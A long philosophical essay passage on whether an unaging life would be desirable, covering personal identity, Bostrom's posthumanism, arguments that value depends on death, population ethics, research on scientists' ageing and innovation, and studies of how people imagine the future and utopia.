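Weighting future years by how many present links survive could make case A much less appealing. A healthy woman with fifty good years left could expect about 2,000 if she stopped ageing. If every year counts equally, that is forty times as many. But if she weights each year by the share of her present links that will survive into it, and those links halve every 50 years, her ordinary fifty years are worth about 36 fully weighted years. The unageing life, with a 0.05 per cent yearly risk of death, is worth about 70. Stopping ageing would then roughly double what she now has to look forward to, or roughly triple it if one link in twenty were durable.

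Those sums measure how much she cares now, not how good the whole life would be for her, since self-interest gives equal weight to every part of a life. The sums will also change as she ages. At 1,000, she will care about the following decades as much as she cares about the next few today, and she may find her first century rather remote.

Parfit's argument permits her to care less about her distant future, but doesn't require it. Weighting her future in this way is also uncomfortable, because an injury she will suffer in 500 years would count for a thousandth of the same injury today, although it will hurt just as much. Parfit worried in a note that such neglect might be morally questionable because it would disenfranchise later selves. If so, letting her distant self go hungry might be more like wronging another person than like being imprudent.

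### Three different losses

People who worry about change over a very long life often treat three different claims as one: that the later being will not be me, that it will be me but I have no reason to care about it, and that it will not be a person at all. Each can be true without the others. If Lewis is right, Methuselah at 900 is not the same person he was at 100, yet he is as much a person as anyone. A woman may know that she will be the prisoner in the cell and still have nothing to live for there. And on some accounts of identity, a body with irreversible brain damage may be the same living human being as before without being a person in the psychological sense.

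Only the last claim bears on whether the far future will contain valuable persons. People alive in the year 5000 could love one another, make discoveries and enjoy their lives whether or not they are numerically the same as people alive now, and whether or not anyone now alive has reason to look forward to being them. Ordinary generations replace one another completely, yet few people conclude that the future will therefore contain no valuable persons.

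Identity can still affect how much value some theories assign to a long life. Suppose one unaging person lives for 2,000 years at one unit of wellbeing a year. On Lewis's view, if we lay his 137-year persons end to end, this is nearly 15 people with 137 units each. The total is still 2,000, but the average drops from 2,000 to 137, which remains above the 80 units of an ordinary life. On a critical-level view with a threshold of 100 units, the contribution falls from 1,900 to about 540. Lewis's metaphysics would therefore matter a good deal to some population ethicists, though none of them would conclude from it that nobody was there.

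The last claim would be true only if self-awareness were lost, or if character and concerns stopped hanging together over time. Whether they hang together depends more on the speed of change than on its total amount. In the calculation above, about 87 per cent of the links survive any given decade, which leaves plenty of room for friendships, plans and regrets, so Methuselah is a person at every age. But continuity alone is a weak guarantee of personhood. If the links halved every week, about 91 per cent would survive each day, and by Parfit's measure the being would still be psychologically continuous from year to year, yet it could hardly finish reading a book, let alone write one.

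Personhood might really lapse in the cases of perpetual absorption and a Teiresias without character, but not all value would necessarily be lost. A mind forever absorbed in delighted contemplation might have no concept of itself and still have moral status, as a newborn baby does, and a hedonist could rate its life very highly.

### Growing up

Williams's dilemma assumes that a character must either stay fixed or break its ties with the past. Thompson replies that a person could cycle through desires over a long life while keeping the ones most important to her. She might take up and drop a hundred hobbies and several careers, but love music and her sister the whole time. The durable links in the table show how much this would help. If one desire in twenty lasts for many centuries, she always has something in common with the woman who began that life.

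Williams could say that the important desires must eventually run out too. That may be true in an endless life, but in an unaging life they need to last only as long as she does. Loss is again the more awkward problem, because she may go on loving her sister for 900 years, but her sister may not live that long.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, defends much larger changes. He defines a posthuman as someone whose capacity for health, thought or emotion greatly exceeds what any human can now reach without new technology. Everyone in case A would qualify on health alone. Bostrom argues that for most people now alive, some way of becoming posthuman could be good. He doesn't claim that every way would be, and he sets aside the costs, the risks and the effects on society.

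Bostrom grants that turning an ordinary man, Joe Bloggs, into Joseph Haydn might do Bloggs no good, even if Haydn had the better life, because Bloggs would lose his memories, goals and personality on the way. Becoming posthuman need not be like that. He thinks the case for survival is best if the changes are gradual, if they add to the person's old abilities without replacing them, and if she freely and competently chooses each step. She should still be able to use her old abilities now and then, and should keep her memories, many of her basic desires and many of her relationships. The change should also make sense as part of her life story. Stopping ageing by itself meets these conditions easily, at least at first. When a condemned man with one day to live is pardoned and can expect another forty years, his life expectancy rises 14,610-fold, but he is still the same person.

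It is harder to show that someone would remain the same person over longer periods. Walter Glannon argued that a life of 200 years or more would be undesirable because memories and intentions could not connect its distant stages. Bostrom replies that he can imagine projects that would take several hundred years, and that old people often remember their early adulthood well. His better point is that Glannon's argument also implies that growing up is undesirable for a small child. Adults can't remember being two, and no two-year-old has plans for the age of forty, yet we think it is a misfortune if a child does not become an adult.

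This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a later life is worthless to a person once the connections have gone. It also counts against weighting the future by connectedness alone, because a toddler would then have little to lose by dying, and most people think she would lose almost everything.

The comparison with childhood is limited because a small child has few settled projects for growing up to destroy. An adult may have a marriage, a faith or an unfinished project, and could reasonably refuse a wonderful future that had no place for them. Bostrom accepts that if Bloggs is so devoted to his wife that he would never go against her deepest wishes, and one of those is that he should not become posthuman, then becoming posthuman might be bad for him all things considered. But Bostrom regards this as a special case. He says that most commitments would survive the change, and that people with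 longer lives and better minds could often honour them more reliably.

### Whose values should judge the change?

Bostrom describes the first stages of an enhancement in which a person gives up four hours of television a day to play the saxophone and write a novel. She stops spending weekends in the pub talking about football with old friends, and instead makes new friends and campaigns for political prisoners. He says her life has improved by any reasonable criteria. Her old friends might disagree. More importantly, she might have disagreed herself if, while she was still going to the pub, she had heard that in ten years football and her friends would bore her.

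We could judge the change by the values a person has before it or by those she has after. If only her earlier values count, a boy of six who finds romance disgusting could rightly refuse to grow up. Bostrom uses this comparison to suggest that we may all be like children about emotions we have never had. He also thinks that people who have a capacity are generally better judges of its value than people who lack it. People with good musical or mathematical ability seem, if anything, keener than others to have more of it.

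But as Bostrom admits, some of them may have developed the ability because they were unusually keen in the first place. A deeper problem with relying on later approval is that a change in what someone values can itself produce that approval. A woman who turned by stages into Rawls's grass-counter would be glad of the change and would pity her former self. We could infer from her gladness that the change had succeeded, but very little about whether it was an improvement.

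The natural compromise of asking her to approve each change as it comes fails over long periods, as strong connectedness does. Suppose that every fifty years she accepts a change that leaves nine-tenths of her values intact. After 1,000 years, about 12 per cent of her original values remain. Even though she approved every change, the last one might have appalled her at the start.

The problem is hardest for preference theorists, who must say which preferences count when a life contains several conflicting sets. Hedonists can judge the later life by how it feels, and objective-list theorists by whether it contains knowledge and friendship, without letting either the earlier or the later woman decide.

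In case A she never has to decide this for a thousand years at once. Stopping ageing doesn't commit her to becoming anyone in particular, and she can resist a change she dislikes when she sees it coming. But a single irreversible transformation would require her to entrust everything she now cares about to the judgement of someone who may no longer care about it. That person's contentment would be weaker evidence than she hoped that she had chosen well.

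## Do love, achievement and social renewal depend on people dying?

Some philosophers think that love, achievement and courage make sense only for beings whose time is short. If so, people who escaped death would lose these goods even if they never got bored and their characters stayed intact. The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued this carefully in the third lecture of *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). Leon Kass, a physician who chaired President George W. Bush's council on bioethics, gave a sterner version of the argument. Martha Nussbaum defended another version before she changed her mind.

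### Stages of life and scarce time

In the lecture *Fear, Death, and Confidence*, Scheffler argues that it is reasonable to fear death, but also that people must die if they are to stay confident that what they do is worth doing. Mortal people pass through stages, from childhood to old age, and judge what counts as an achievement partly by the stage they have reached. They understand safety and gain by contrast with danger and loss, and death is the gravest loss. They also have too little time for everything they might do, so they have to decide what is worth doing.

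Scheffler told the interviewer Richard Marshall that people who wish to live for ever often wish for some version of their present lives to go on. He finds the wish confused, because scarcity of time has shaped those lives throughout, and nobody knows what, if anything, would matter to beings without that scarcity. The John Templeton Foundation compares his view with John Rawls's account of justice. Rawls thought that questions of justice arise only where goods are moderately scarce, since people with plenty of everything have no need to divide it fairly. Scheffler similarly treats moderate scarcity of time as a condition of value.

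Scheffler is discussing people who never die, so only some of his argument applies to case A, in which people don't age but can still die. An unaging woman can lose a leg, a husband or her life, so she can understand danger and loss. Her time is also limited, but because her yearly risk of death is constant, she can expect another 2,000 years when she is 30 and another 2,000 when she is 1,900. She never reaches an age that gives her reason to think it is now or never. ArtsJournal's *So You Think Immortality Would Be Grand, Do You?* describes Scheffler's picture of life as one with a fixed, though usually unknown, time limit. Case A has no such limit, so his point about the stages of life applies to unaging life almost as fully as to unending life.

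It is less clear that losing the stages would damage her values. Many stages depend on what people do rather than on their age. She could be an apprentice, a new parent, a widow and then an apprentice again. People have also adapted to large changes in life expectancy. *Recent Developments in the Ethics, Science, and Politics of Life-Extension* (Bostrom, 2005) gives a life expectancy of about 23 years in ancient Rome and a world average of 64 at the time of writing. Deaths in childhood account for much of that gap, so adults gained less time than the figures suggest. Still, few people think that modern adults love their friends less because they expect to keep them for longer.

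The argument about scarcity is stronger. MacLean (2024), in *Longevity*, observes that a project is valuable partly because we chose it over others we will never have time for. Suppose a woman would like to try ten careers of 40 years each. Today she has to pick one or two. In case A, she has an 82 per cent chance of living the 400 years she needs for all ten, so she mostly has to decide what order to do them in. We would then learn less about her from her choice of medicine than we would today.

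Other things would still be scarce. She could give her full attention to only one person at a time, and a child's first steps would come only once. Only one person can be the first to prove a theorem, and only one can hold a particular chair or live in the house by the harbour. Some of these scarcities would get worse if nobody aged, because people in good positions would keep them.

### Courage, parenthood and promises

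In his essay "L'Chaim and Its Limits" (2001), Kass argued that people would stop making their days count if the number were not limited. He asked whether professional tennis players would enjoy playing a quarter more tennis. He also thought that nobility requires people to be vulnerable, and that Homer's immortal gods are shallow compared with Homer's mortals. Kass made this argument against much smaller extensions of life as well as against living for ever.

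Nussbaum drew on the same gods in her early work. Tsuruta's *The Makropulos Case Reconsidered* quotes the philosopher Todd May's summary of her view. On this view, immortals could not be courageous, because they could not risk their lives for anything. Moderation would matter less to them because excess could not threaten their bodies, and justice would lose its urgency because nobody could die of neglect.

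In case A, courage would mean risking more than it does now. Suppose that rescuing a child from a fire has a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing the rescuer. A rescuer with 50 years left loses half a year on average, but an unaging rescuer loses 20 years. The main worry is that people with so much to lose might become too timid to join the fire brigade, or even to ski.

Nobody could risk death in an unending life, but Tsuruta points out that immortality would not remove every restriction. Someone who could not die could still face pain, disgrace or the loss of a friend to do what was right. A whistleblower who risked prison would need more courage if the sentence could last forever. Justice would still matter too, because hunger would cause suffering even if it never killed anyone. Pereira and Timmerman note that by 2013 Nussbaum was no longer a strict opponent of immortality.

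Parenthood seems to depend on death even less. In case A, small children would still be helpless and easily hurt, and their parents would still love them. But raising children would take up a much smaller part of life. Twenty years is a third of a 60-year adulthood and 1 per cent of a 2,000-year one. Parents and children would then know each other for centuries as adults of almost the same age, and no one can say whether the relationship would feel like family or like an old friendship. Kass objected instead that having children involves being open to being replaced, which is at odds with wanting to live on and on. His objection applies best to a society in which the old leave no room for the young.

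A promise to love someone for ever is harder to carry over to a much longer life. Suppose a married couple has a one-in-a-thousand chance of separating each year. Over 50 years, 95 per cent of such couples would stay together. In case A, the chance that either spouse dies in a given year is also about one in a thousand, so about half of these marriages would end in death and half in separation. In an unending life, every such marriage would eventually end in separation unless the yearly chance of separating fell towards zero quickly enough.

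Couples in case A might promise each other a century and then decide whether to promise another. They would lose something, since a vow is partly meant to settle whether they will stay together. But having a partner who was free to leave and stayed is also valuable. In general, a value that now depends on death may be replaced by one that doesn't. Nursing the sick is admirable and depends on sickness, yet nobody would preserve a disease so that people could keep nursing. Scheffler is right that we can't say what immortals would value, but it doesn't follow that they would value nothing, or that what they valued would be worse.

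### Achievement without a deadline

Aaron Smuts argues that achievement in particular would suffer. According to Pereira and Timmerman, he thinks immortals would put everything off and end up permanently frustrated by whatever lay beyond their abilities. He also thinks they would take no pride in successes that came from diligence alone, since with infinite time even a monkey at a typewriter will produce Shakespeare's plays.

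In case A, the typing monkey gives people no reason to take less pride in their achievements. A monkey with 27 keys, for the letters and the space, that typed a fresh string of 18 characters every second would need nearly two billion billion years, on average, to type "to be or not to be". Two thousand years of practice won't replace talent either. Tsuruta says that practising the piano for ten hours a day for a hundred years would not enable her to play like Glenn Gould. Even in an unending life, a poem that someone wrote by understanding grief would differ from the same words produced by chance.

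Frustration is a better objection to a long life, but it applies to short lives too. Most people learn by forty that they will never play the piano like Glenn Gould, and many still enjoy playing it.

David Beglin, whose argument Pereira and Timmerman also report, worries that if a person has thousands of projects over her life, each may matter less to her. This could happen in an unaging life too, but she would divide her attention mainly among the projects she has at the time. If she has five under way in any given decade, she can take each as seriously as someone with an ordinary lifespan who has five under way. A novel she finished 800 years ago needn't make her present one seem trivial, though it might if she kept count of all her projects.

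*Death and Value Reignition* (Anderson 2014) argues that people can live any finite span well, even 100 million years. They may lose their categorical desires, the ones that give them reason to go on living, but the sense that time is running out can revive them. Someone who could never die would not have that sense. The paper is right to distinguish unaging life from unending life, but it makes recovering those desires sound too easy. An unaging person would know that she could die tomorrow, but people today know that too, and most of them ignore it. The approach of old age often makes them act, and she would never experience it.

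### One long life or ten short ones

Even if everyone in case A kept love and achievement, the society might be worse for having fewer new people. In the early 1990s, the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer used this concern to argue against developing an imaginary drug. His critic Russell Blackford describes the argument in a 2009 article for IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology. The drug slows ageing from middle age, so that people live about 150 years instead of 75. Their extra years are well worth having but slightly less happy than the first 75, because their health is like that of people in their sixties or seventies today and life has lost some of its freshness. Since resources are limited, only half as many people can be born.

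Suppose that a year of life is worth one unit before the age of 75 and 0.9 afterwards. Over 150 years, one place on Earth can go to two people without the drug, one after the other, who have 150 units between them, or to one person with it, who has 142.5. Singer wanted the greatest total and concluded that we should not develop the drug. But anyone who took it would have a much better life, with 142.5 units instead of 75.

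Blackford thinks Singer applied the wrong test. In his view, a benevolent person wants whatever lives there are to go well, and doesn't try to raise the total by adding people. This is attractive in Singer's case, but as a general rule it implies that one superb life is better than a thousand lives that are almost as good. Blackford can avoid that result because he also accepts other values, including complex and creative cultures, but those cultures may depend on the arrival of new people.

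Singer was later friendlier to such research. In a newspaper column, Singer (2012) argued that even a small chance that Aubrey de Grey was right made de Grey's anti-ageing foundation, which had a budget of about $4 million a year, a better bet than areas of medicine with far more money.

On the total view, the answer depends on how the value of a year changes over a long life. If 100 people live for 1,000 years each, they live 100,000 years in total, the same as 1,000 people who live for 100 years each.

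| Assumption | 100 people, 1,000 years each | 1,000 people, 100 years each |
|---|---|---|
| Every year is worth 1 unit | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Each century is worth 10% less than the one before | about 65,100 | 100,000 |
| Each century is worth 1% more than the one before | about 104,600 | 100,000 |
| Every year is worth 1 unit and each death costs 5 | 99,500 | 95,000 |

The last row includes the harm of dying and grieving, which Singer's sum leaves out. Both are bad in themselves, and the short-lived group goes through them ten times as often. If each death subtracts 5 units, the years after a person's hundredth birthday can be worth up to 5 per cent less than the earlier ones before the long lives lose their advantage. If each death subtracts 20 units, the limit is 20 per cent. So even on the total view, a modest loss of freshness isn't enough to show that long lives are worse.

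The philosopher John Broome uses the term "complete utilitarian" for someone who ignores how wellbeing is divided between lives. MacLean reports that Broome rejects this view because we think it better to save a baby than to let her die and have another. But Broome is unsure whether keeping a 100-year-old alive for another century would be better than having a new person live for that century.

MacLean is much surer that it would not be. He imagines two worlds with equal, constant populations, in which everyone stays healthy until near the end. People live for 80 years in one and 100 in the other. Over five centuries, a quarter more people live in the first world than in the second. MacLean sees no reason to think the second is better. He thinks an extra twenty years adds nothing important to a full life, and that "new blood" improves a society's music, its food and probably most other things.

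One of his own examples makes this doubtful for case A. He says a third week in Spain does not improve a good two-week holiday, but staying for a year would make it a different kind of trip with different goals. A life of 2,000 years is more like the year in Spain. MacLean also counts immigrants among the new blood, and a society can welcome immigrants without anyone having to die.

### What happens when a leading scientist dies

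Case A would have far fewer young people than MacLean's longer-lived world. A city of a million with a steady population and a life expectancy of 80 years has about 12,500 births a year and 225,000 residents under 18. With a yearly death rate of 0.05 per cent, it would have about 500 births a year and 9,000 residents under 18. If new ideas come mainly from new people, having so few of them would be a serious loss.

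The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this claim in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* They studied 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States, 452 of whom died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. They matched 3,076 narrow subfields in which these 452 had been working with 31,142 subfields of similar scientists who were still alive, and compared how output changed in the two groups after each death.

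Papers by the dead scientists' former collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the comparison subfields. Papers by people who had never worked with them rose by 8.6 per cent. The increase was largest among the most cited work, at about 38 per cent for the top 1 per cent of papers by citations. The new papers addressed the subfield's mainstream questions but drew on ideas from elsewhere.

The dead scientists had rarely blocked newcomers directly, since fewer than one in a hundred sat on a panel that awarded federal grants. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. After the scientist's death, collaborators may have kept some subfields closed. The number of papers by outsiders rose less where the collaborators had more control over funding, although the estimates are imprecise.

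This is good evidence that a dominant scientist can hold back rival approaches, but weaker evidence that science needs people to die. Non-collaborators published no more in total after the deaths, so they had moved their work from other subfields. The effect was also small and uncertain when the scientist died at an advanced age, so dominance seems to be more of a problem than age. If so, a scientist who gave up her laboratory and moved to a new subject might open up her old field without dying. Azoulay and colleagues decline to draw policy conclusions. They suggest that gatekeeping may help a young field, and that the prospect of controlling a field may encourage people to take risks.

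In a larger study of ageing itself, published in *Science* in 2026, Haochuan Cui and colleagues found that scientists become less likely to write "disruptive" papers as their careers go on. The Jerusalem Post reported that the average age of the papers a scientist cites rises by about a month with each year of her career. It would rise by a year each year if she stopped reading altogether, so most older scientists evidently keep up fairly well. But at the same rate, the average would be about 83 years higher after 1,000 years of her career than at the start.

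Older researchers also pass the habit on by steering younger colleagues towards older work when they run laboratories and review papers, according to Pittwire (2026). Some of the pressure comes from other people, and stopping biological ageing would not remove it. In the University of Chicago's *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, James Evans, one of Cui's co-authors, compares well-known scientists to ageing musicians whose fans want only the old hits.

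Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, doubt that the study measured innovation at all. Its index divides the later papers that cite a given paper or its references into three groups. If *i* of them cite the paper without its references, *j* cite both, and *k* cite only the references, then

*D* = (*i* − *j*)/(*i* + *j* + *k*).

A paper with only three citations can score 0.33 on the disruption index if two of the citing papers cite none of its references. Using the study's own data, Larrègue and Gingras found that Iraq ranked as the most disruptive country, with positive scores for 57.5 per cent of its papers, against 26.9 per cent for China, although scientists' careers were almost equally long on average in both. They conclude that the index reflects differences in citing habits. That seems a strong reason not to treat a falling score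 as proof that older scientists have fewer new ideas.

Other evidence suggests that age matters less than it seems to. Penn Today's *Older Scientists Are Touted as Offering Untapped Value* describes a Northeastern University analysis that found scientists publish less as they age, but their creativity and impact don't decline. *The Gerontocratization of Science* (2024) offers another explanation for why old work remains prominent. Publications from the past twenty years make up 60 per cent of all academic output, and in the paper's citation model, growth this fast is enough to keep established works the most cited, whatever the age of the researchers.

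Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, compared scientists who keep entering new fields with those who stay put. They measured how the number of fields a scientist has worked in (*F*) grows with the number of papers (*N*), using *F* ∼ *N*^β. Herbert Simon, who moved between economics, psychology and computer science, had a β of 0.72, so doubling his papers meant about 65 per cent more fields. For the physicist Giovanni Abbiendi, with a β of 0.23, the same doubling meant about 17 per cent more.

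Among 87,419 scientists with careers of at least 40 years, disruptiveness fell with career age in every group. But the quarter with the highest β were about as disruptive late in their careers as the quarter with the lowest β were at the start. Lin and colleagues used the same disputed index, and people who like changing fields may also differ in other ways. Still, the result fits the evidence that after scientists died, the new work came from people who had moved in from other fields. An unaging society could try to encourage such moves, although generalists publish fewer papers and have become rarer.

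### Power, foresight and skill

People who hold power have less reason to move on than scientists do. If the nine justices of the US Supreme Court served for life and each had a 0.05 per cent chance of dying in any given year, a death would create a vacancy about once every 220 years. If a fortune grew 1 per cent a year faster than the economy, its size relative to the economy would be about 20 times as large after 300 years. Families can already pass on fortunes, but when someone dies they often divide the money among heirs or pay tax on it. Death also ends the rule of some dictators whom people cannot remove.

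Fixed terms, compulsory rotation and taxes on wealth could bring about some social renewal without anyone dying. But the people who would have to adopt these rules are often the ones who would lose by them, so it might be too late to introduce them once rulers have stopped ageing.

Long lives could also improve how people treat the future. A person in case A has a 90 per cent chance of being alive in 200 years, so rising seas and leaking nuclear waste become her own problem. She may care less about that later self, because few of her present psychological links will survive, but she still has more self-interest in the distant future than anyone has now. Scheffler thinks people already care more than they realise about those who will live after them, so self-interest would add to that concern, unless it gradually replaced it.

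Skill would also last longer. A surgeon who trains for 15 years and practises for 30 spends a third of her career learning, and everything she can't write down or teach is lost when she retires. An unaging surgeon could practise for centuries, though she would have to retrain as medicine changed. This kind of loss may partly explain why the dead scientists' collaborators produced less. The Pittsburgh researcher Lingfei Wu, another of Cui's co-authors, recommends twenty-year-old papers to his students, and Pittwire describes the habit as one way a field keeps its memory.

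## Are the futures we imagine only the present with its faults removed?

Case A is today's society without ageing. Most people who imagine a better future seem to do so in the same way, by starting from the world they know and fixing or removing what they dislike. If nobody can do much else, our ideas about how good the future could be are mostly ideas about what is wrong now.

### Small improvements to familiar things

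Mastroianni and Ludwin-Peery (2022), in *Things could be better*, came across this habit by accident. They had guessed that people would find it easier to imagine improvements to things they think are bad, such as Congress, than to things they like, such as their phones. To test this, they asked 91 people to list things they often think about or use, and kept 52 of those things.

In Study 1, another 243 people each saw six of these items, chosen at random, and said how each could be different. They then rated the change they had imagined from −3 (much worse) to 3 (much better). The average was above zero for all 52 items, and about 90 per cent of participants leaned towards improvements. Their suggestions included a waterproof phone and YouTube without adverts. Pets scored highest when people rated things as they are now, but participants still thought that pets could be healthier or able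 to talk, and one suggested that they could be immortal.

The wording of the question does not seem to explain why people imagine improvements. When the researchers asked 169 people how they would interpret "How could it be different?", a slight majority said they would take it as a request for improvements, but most took "better or worse" as a request for a mixture. The researchers then asked 158 more people how things could be "better or worse" or "worse or better", and the ratings hardly changed. The result was the same among 95 Poles answering in English and 307 people in China answering in Mandarin, and depressed or anxious participants imagined improvements as readily as anyone else.

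Improvements aren't easier to think of, either. In the last study, 187 people could earn a small bonus by listing more ideas than average. Those asked for improvements listed about 5, while those asked for ways to make things worse listed about 5.5.

These findings don't quite show optimism, because people can wish for an improvement, such as a dog that talks, without expecting it to happen. Participants also rated how likely each change was, from 0 to 100, and the most common rating for an improvement was 0.

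The studies concern familiar things, though, not life in the year 5000. Participants changed one thing at a time and left the rest of the world as it was, so the results are far from showing that people cannot picture a very different future. The answers do suggest that a repair or an extra feature usually comes to mind first.

### Worse futures for the country

People are often much gloomier about their country than about their own lives. In *Staying positive in a dystopian future*, Shrikanth and colleagues (2018) asked 691 participants in North America what they were excited or worried about, for themselves and for their nation. Participants listed more good things than bad for their own lives, but more bad than good for the nation. Other researchers have found the same gloom about the nation in France and Turkey. *Implicit intertemporal trajectories in cognitive representations of the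 self and nation* reports it in Britain too, where how people felt their own lives were going was only weakly related to how they felt the country was going.

In experiments reported in *Collective Future Thinking* (Peña, 2025), Americans were about equally pessimistic about the future whether they had first seen cheerful or bleak examples of other people's predictions. But how researchers ask the question may matter. *Valence-based biases in collective temporal thought* (Yao, Multhaup and Salter, 2025) lists an exception in which Americans simply named events from the next fifty years, without a prompt for hopes or worries, and their answers were neutral overall.

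It also varies between countries. Wang, Mert and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese anticipate their country's future to be as bright as their personal future*, asked Chinese participants to imagine events in either their own future or China's and rate them from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive). For events 10 to 15 years away, 226 students gave average ratings of 5.36 for their own lives and 5.67 for the country. Among 220 other adults, the figures were 5.74 and 5.79. Each person imagined only one kind of future, so nobody could deliberately make the two match. Earlier researchers had suggested that national identity, satisfaction with the state of the country and upbeat news coverage explain this pattern. Berntsen and Rubin (2024), in *Collectives Closer to the Self Are Anticipated to Have a Brighter Future*, propose more generally that people expect better things for groups they feel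 close to.

These findings don't contradict Mastroianni and Ludwin-Peery, who asked people how things could be different, not what they expected to happen. Someone can imagine a less corrupt government and still expect a more corrupt one, so we can't treat imagining improvements as a general belief in progress. We also can't learn much about the far future from the studies of nations, since most of them cover only about the next 15 years.

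### Do people think they have finished changing?

In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) studied how more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 saw their past and future selves. In one study, 7,519 adults filled in a short personality questionnaire about themselves today, then filled it in again either as they would have answered ten years earlier or as they expected to answer ten years later. The researchers compared the forecasts of people of a given age with the memories of people ten years older, so that both covered the same decade of life. Throughout the age range, people predicted less change than those ten years older remembered.

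The pattern was similar when 2,717 people rated their values, and when 7,130 people said whether their best friend and their favourite food, music, hobby and holiday had changed or would change. In a smaller study, people said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years. Those asked about their favourite band from ten years ago would pay $80 to see it the following week. Quoidbach and colleagues concluded that people of every age think they have recently become the person they will be for the rest of their lives.

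Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the researchers had not followed anyone to see how much they really changed. The researchers did compare their results with a survey that had tracked 3,808 Americans for about ten years, and it showed roughly as much change as their own participants remembered. But that survey used a different questionnaire. The concert prices are also hard to interpret, because fans know whether an old favourite has gone downhill and can still hope that a new one won't.

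Jarrett's other objection, about the direction of change, is more serious. Suppose a man's extraversion score is equally likely to rise or fall by one point over the next decade. His best forecast is his present score, so he predicts no change, although he is certain to change by one point. In general, if *X* is the change,

|E(*X*)| ≤ E(|*X*|),

which means that the size of the expected change can't exceed the expected size of the change. People could know exactly how changeable they are and still seem to suffer from the illusion. The question about best friends has a similar flaw. If 40 per cent of people change their best friend in a decade, everyone who gives the likelier answer will say "the same", and 40 per cent of them will be wrong.

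Quoidbach and colleagues had already partly answered this. They asked 1,163 people how much they had changed or would change "as a person", which they could answer without naming a direction of change. They still predicted less change than people ten years older remembered. This is probably the best evidence in the paper, but it depends on the older people's memories.

Harris and Busseri (2019) later compared forecasts with what happened in *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction?*, using data from 2,390 Americans surveyed three times, about nine years apart. In the second round, respondents rated their lives at 7.98 on average, on a scale from 0 to 10, and expected 8.20 in ten years. Nine years later the average was 7.94. Younger and middle-aged people had expected too much improvement, and older people had expected too much decline.

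Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, replied that individuals can change a great deal while the average stays steady, just as the lifts in a skyscraper can move while their average height stays the same. When they measured the size of each person's change, regardless of direction, they found that people had predicted too little. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the ‘end of history illusion’*, confirmed this in their own sample, where the average predicted change was 0.82 points and the average actual change was 0.97. But only 36 per cent of people in that sample had expected too little change, while 38 per cent were right and 26 per cent had expected too much.

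A gap of 0.15 points is small, and the inequality above means that sensible forecasters could produce it without any illusion. Measurement noise could also produce it, because someone whose feelings about life haven't changed in nine years may still tick 8 on one day and 7 on another.

*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) provides a better account of the error. In one of its two studies, 155 American college students rated their personalities on 100-point scales, predicted their ratings for a year later, and rated themselves again after that year.

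| Students whose ratings | Change they had predicted | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Rose over the year | +7.7 | +13.1 |
| Fell over the year | +3.6 | −12.3 |

Part of this contrast is inevitable, because if change is hard to predict, students who decline will usually have expected to do better. It is fairer to compare the averages for all 155 students, who predicted a rise of about 5.7 points and achieved about 0.3. They expected to change but did not foresee most of the decline.

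Newer evidence suggests that people do think of personality as too fixed. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change on average between the ages of 15 and 90. The five main personality traits were among the seven they thought changed least. Wright and colleagues also analysed surveys that had followed 166,971 people in four countries. Over that age range, average extraversion fell by 0.78 standard deviations and life satisfaction by 0.51. But the participants were judging people in general, and the comparison shows only that they underrated personality change relative to other kinds, not that they underrated change overall.

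It is therefore doubtful that people think they have stopped changing. They more likely picture their future selves much as Mastroianni and Ludwin-Peery's participants pictured their phones, as the current model with improvements. So a woman who says in a survey about long life that she would like to live for 1,000 years may be imagining herself as she is now, perhaps a little wiser, for the whole of that time. If most of her present memories and aims would fade within a few centuries, her answer is about a different life from the one she would lead.

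### Why described utopias put people off

Writers who try to describe a wholly better world rarely make it attractive. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, collected descriptions of utopias and asked several hundred people to rate the most appealing ones, along with some of his own. He reports in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* that none averaged as high as 4 on a five-point scale. The highest-rated was a world in which everyone is rich and free to live as they like, which surprised him because most of the respondents were on the political left. A utopia built around government scored very badly.

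Karnofsky thinks that descriptions of utopia tend to fail in three ways. They sound dull, because challenge and conflict give people much of their satisfaction and even their humour. They sound uniform, because describing daily life in detail means picking one way of living, which few readers will want. And they sound alien, because people value many things about their present lives that they couldn't easily list, and notice when something is missing. His example is *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's novel about a planned community whose members work four hours a day and spend the rest of their time on art, chess and tennis. Each detail sounds like an improvement, but when Karnofsky pictures the whole he sees fake smiles. A writer can avoid this by promising only freedom and choice, but that gives readers little to picture.

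Single improvements scored much higher in the same survey. In Karnofsky's *Visualizing Utopia*, "no one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and the absence of discrimination by race or gender all score 4.5 or more. Part of the reason may be arithmetic. If a description has ten features, and each is acceptable to 90 per cent of readers independently of the others, only about 35 per cent will accept all ten. A single improvement also leaves the rest of the world unspecified, so readers can fill it in with the lives they have.

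Karnofsky uses this contrast to arrange possible utopias from cautious to radical. The cautious ones only remove clearly bad things from the present, first cancer alone, then other diseases, hunger, violence and racism as well. Moorhouse and MacAskill's common-sense utopia, a rich and peaceful society without today's obvious faults, belongs near the cautious end. In the most radical, everyone always feels the greatest possible pleasure, which many people regard as a nightmare.

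Karnofsky puts two other worlds in between. In one, nobody has to work for food or medical care, and people spend their time on science, games and extraordinary kinds of art. To hear one "song", for instance, a listener first lives through about fifty years of a fictional life, including a long marriage and its collapse, and then walks into a bar where a band is playing it. People still compete, envy one another and fail. The other world is the same except that nearly everyone is much calmer, and he admits that it already sounds a little duller and stranger.

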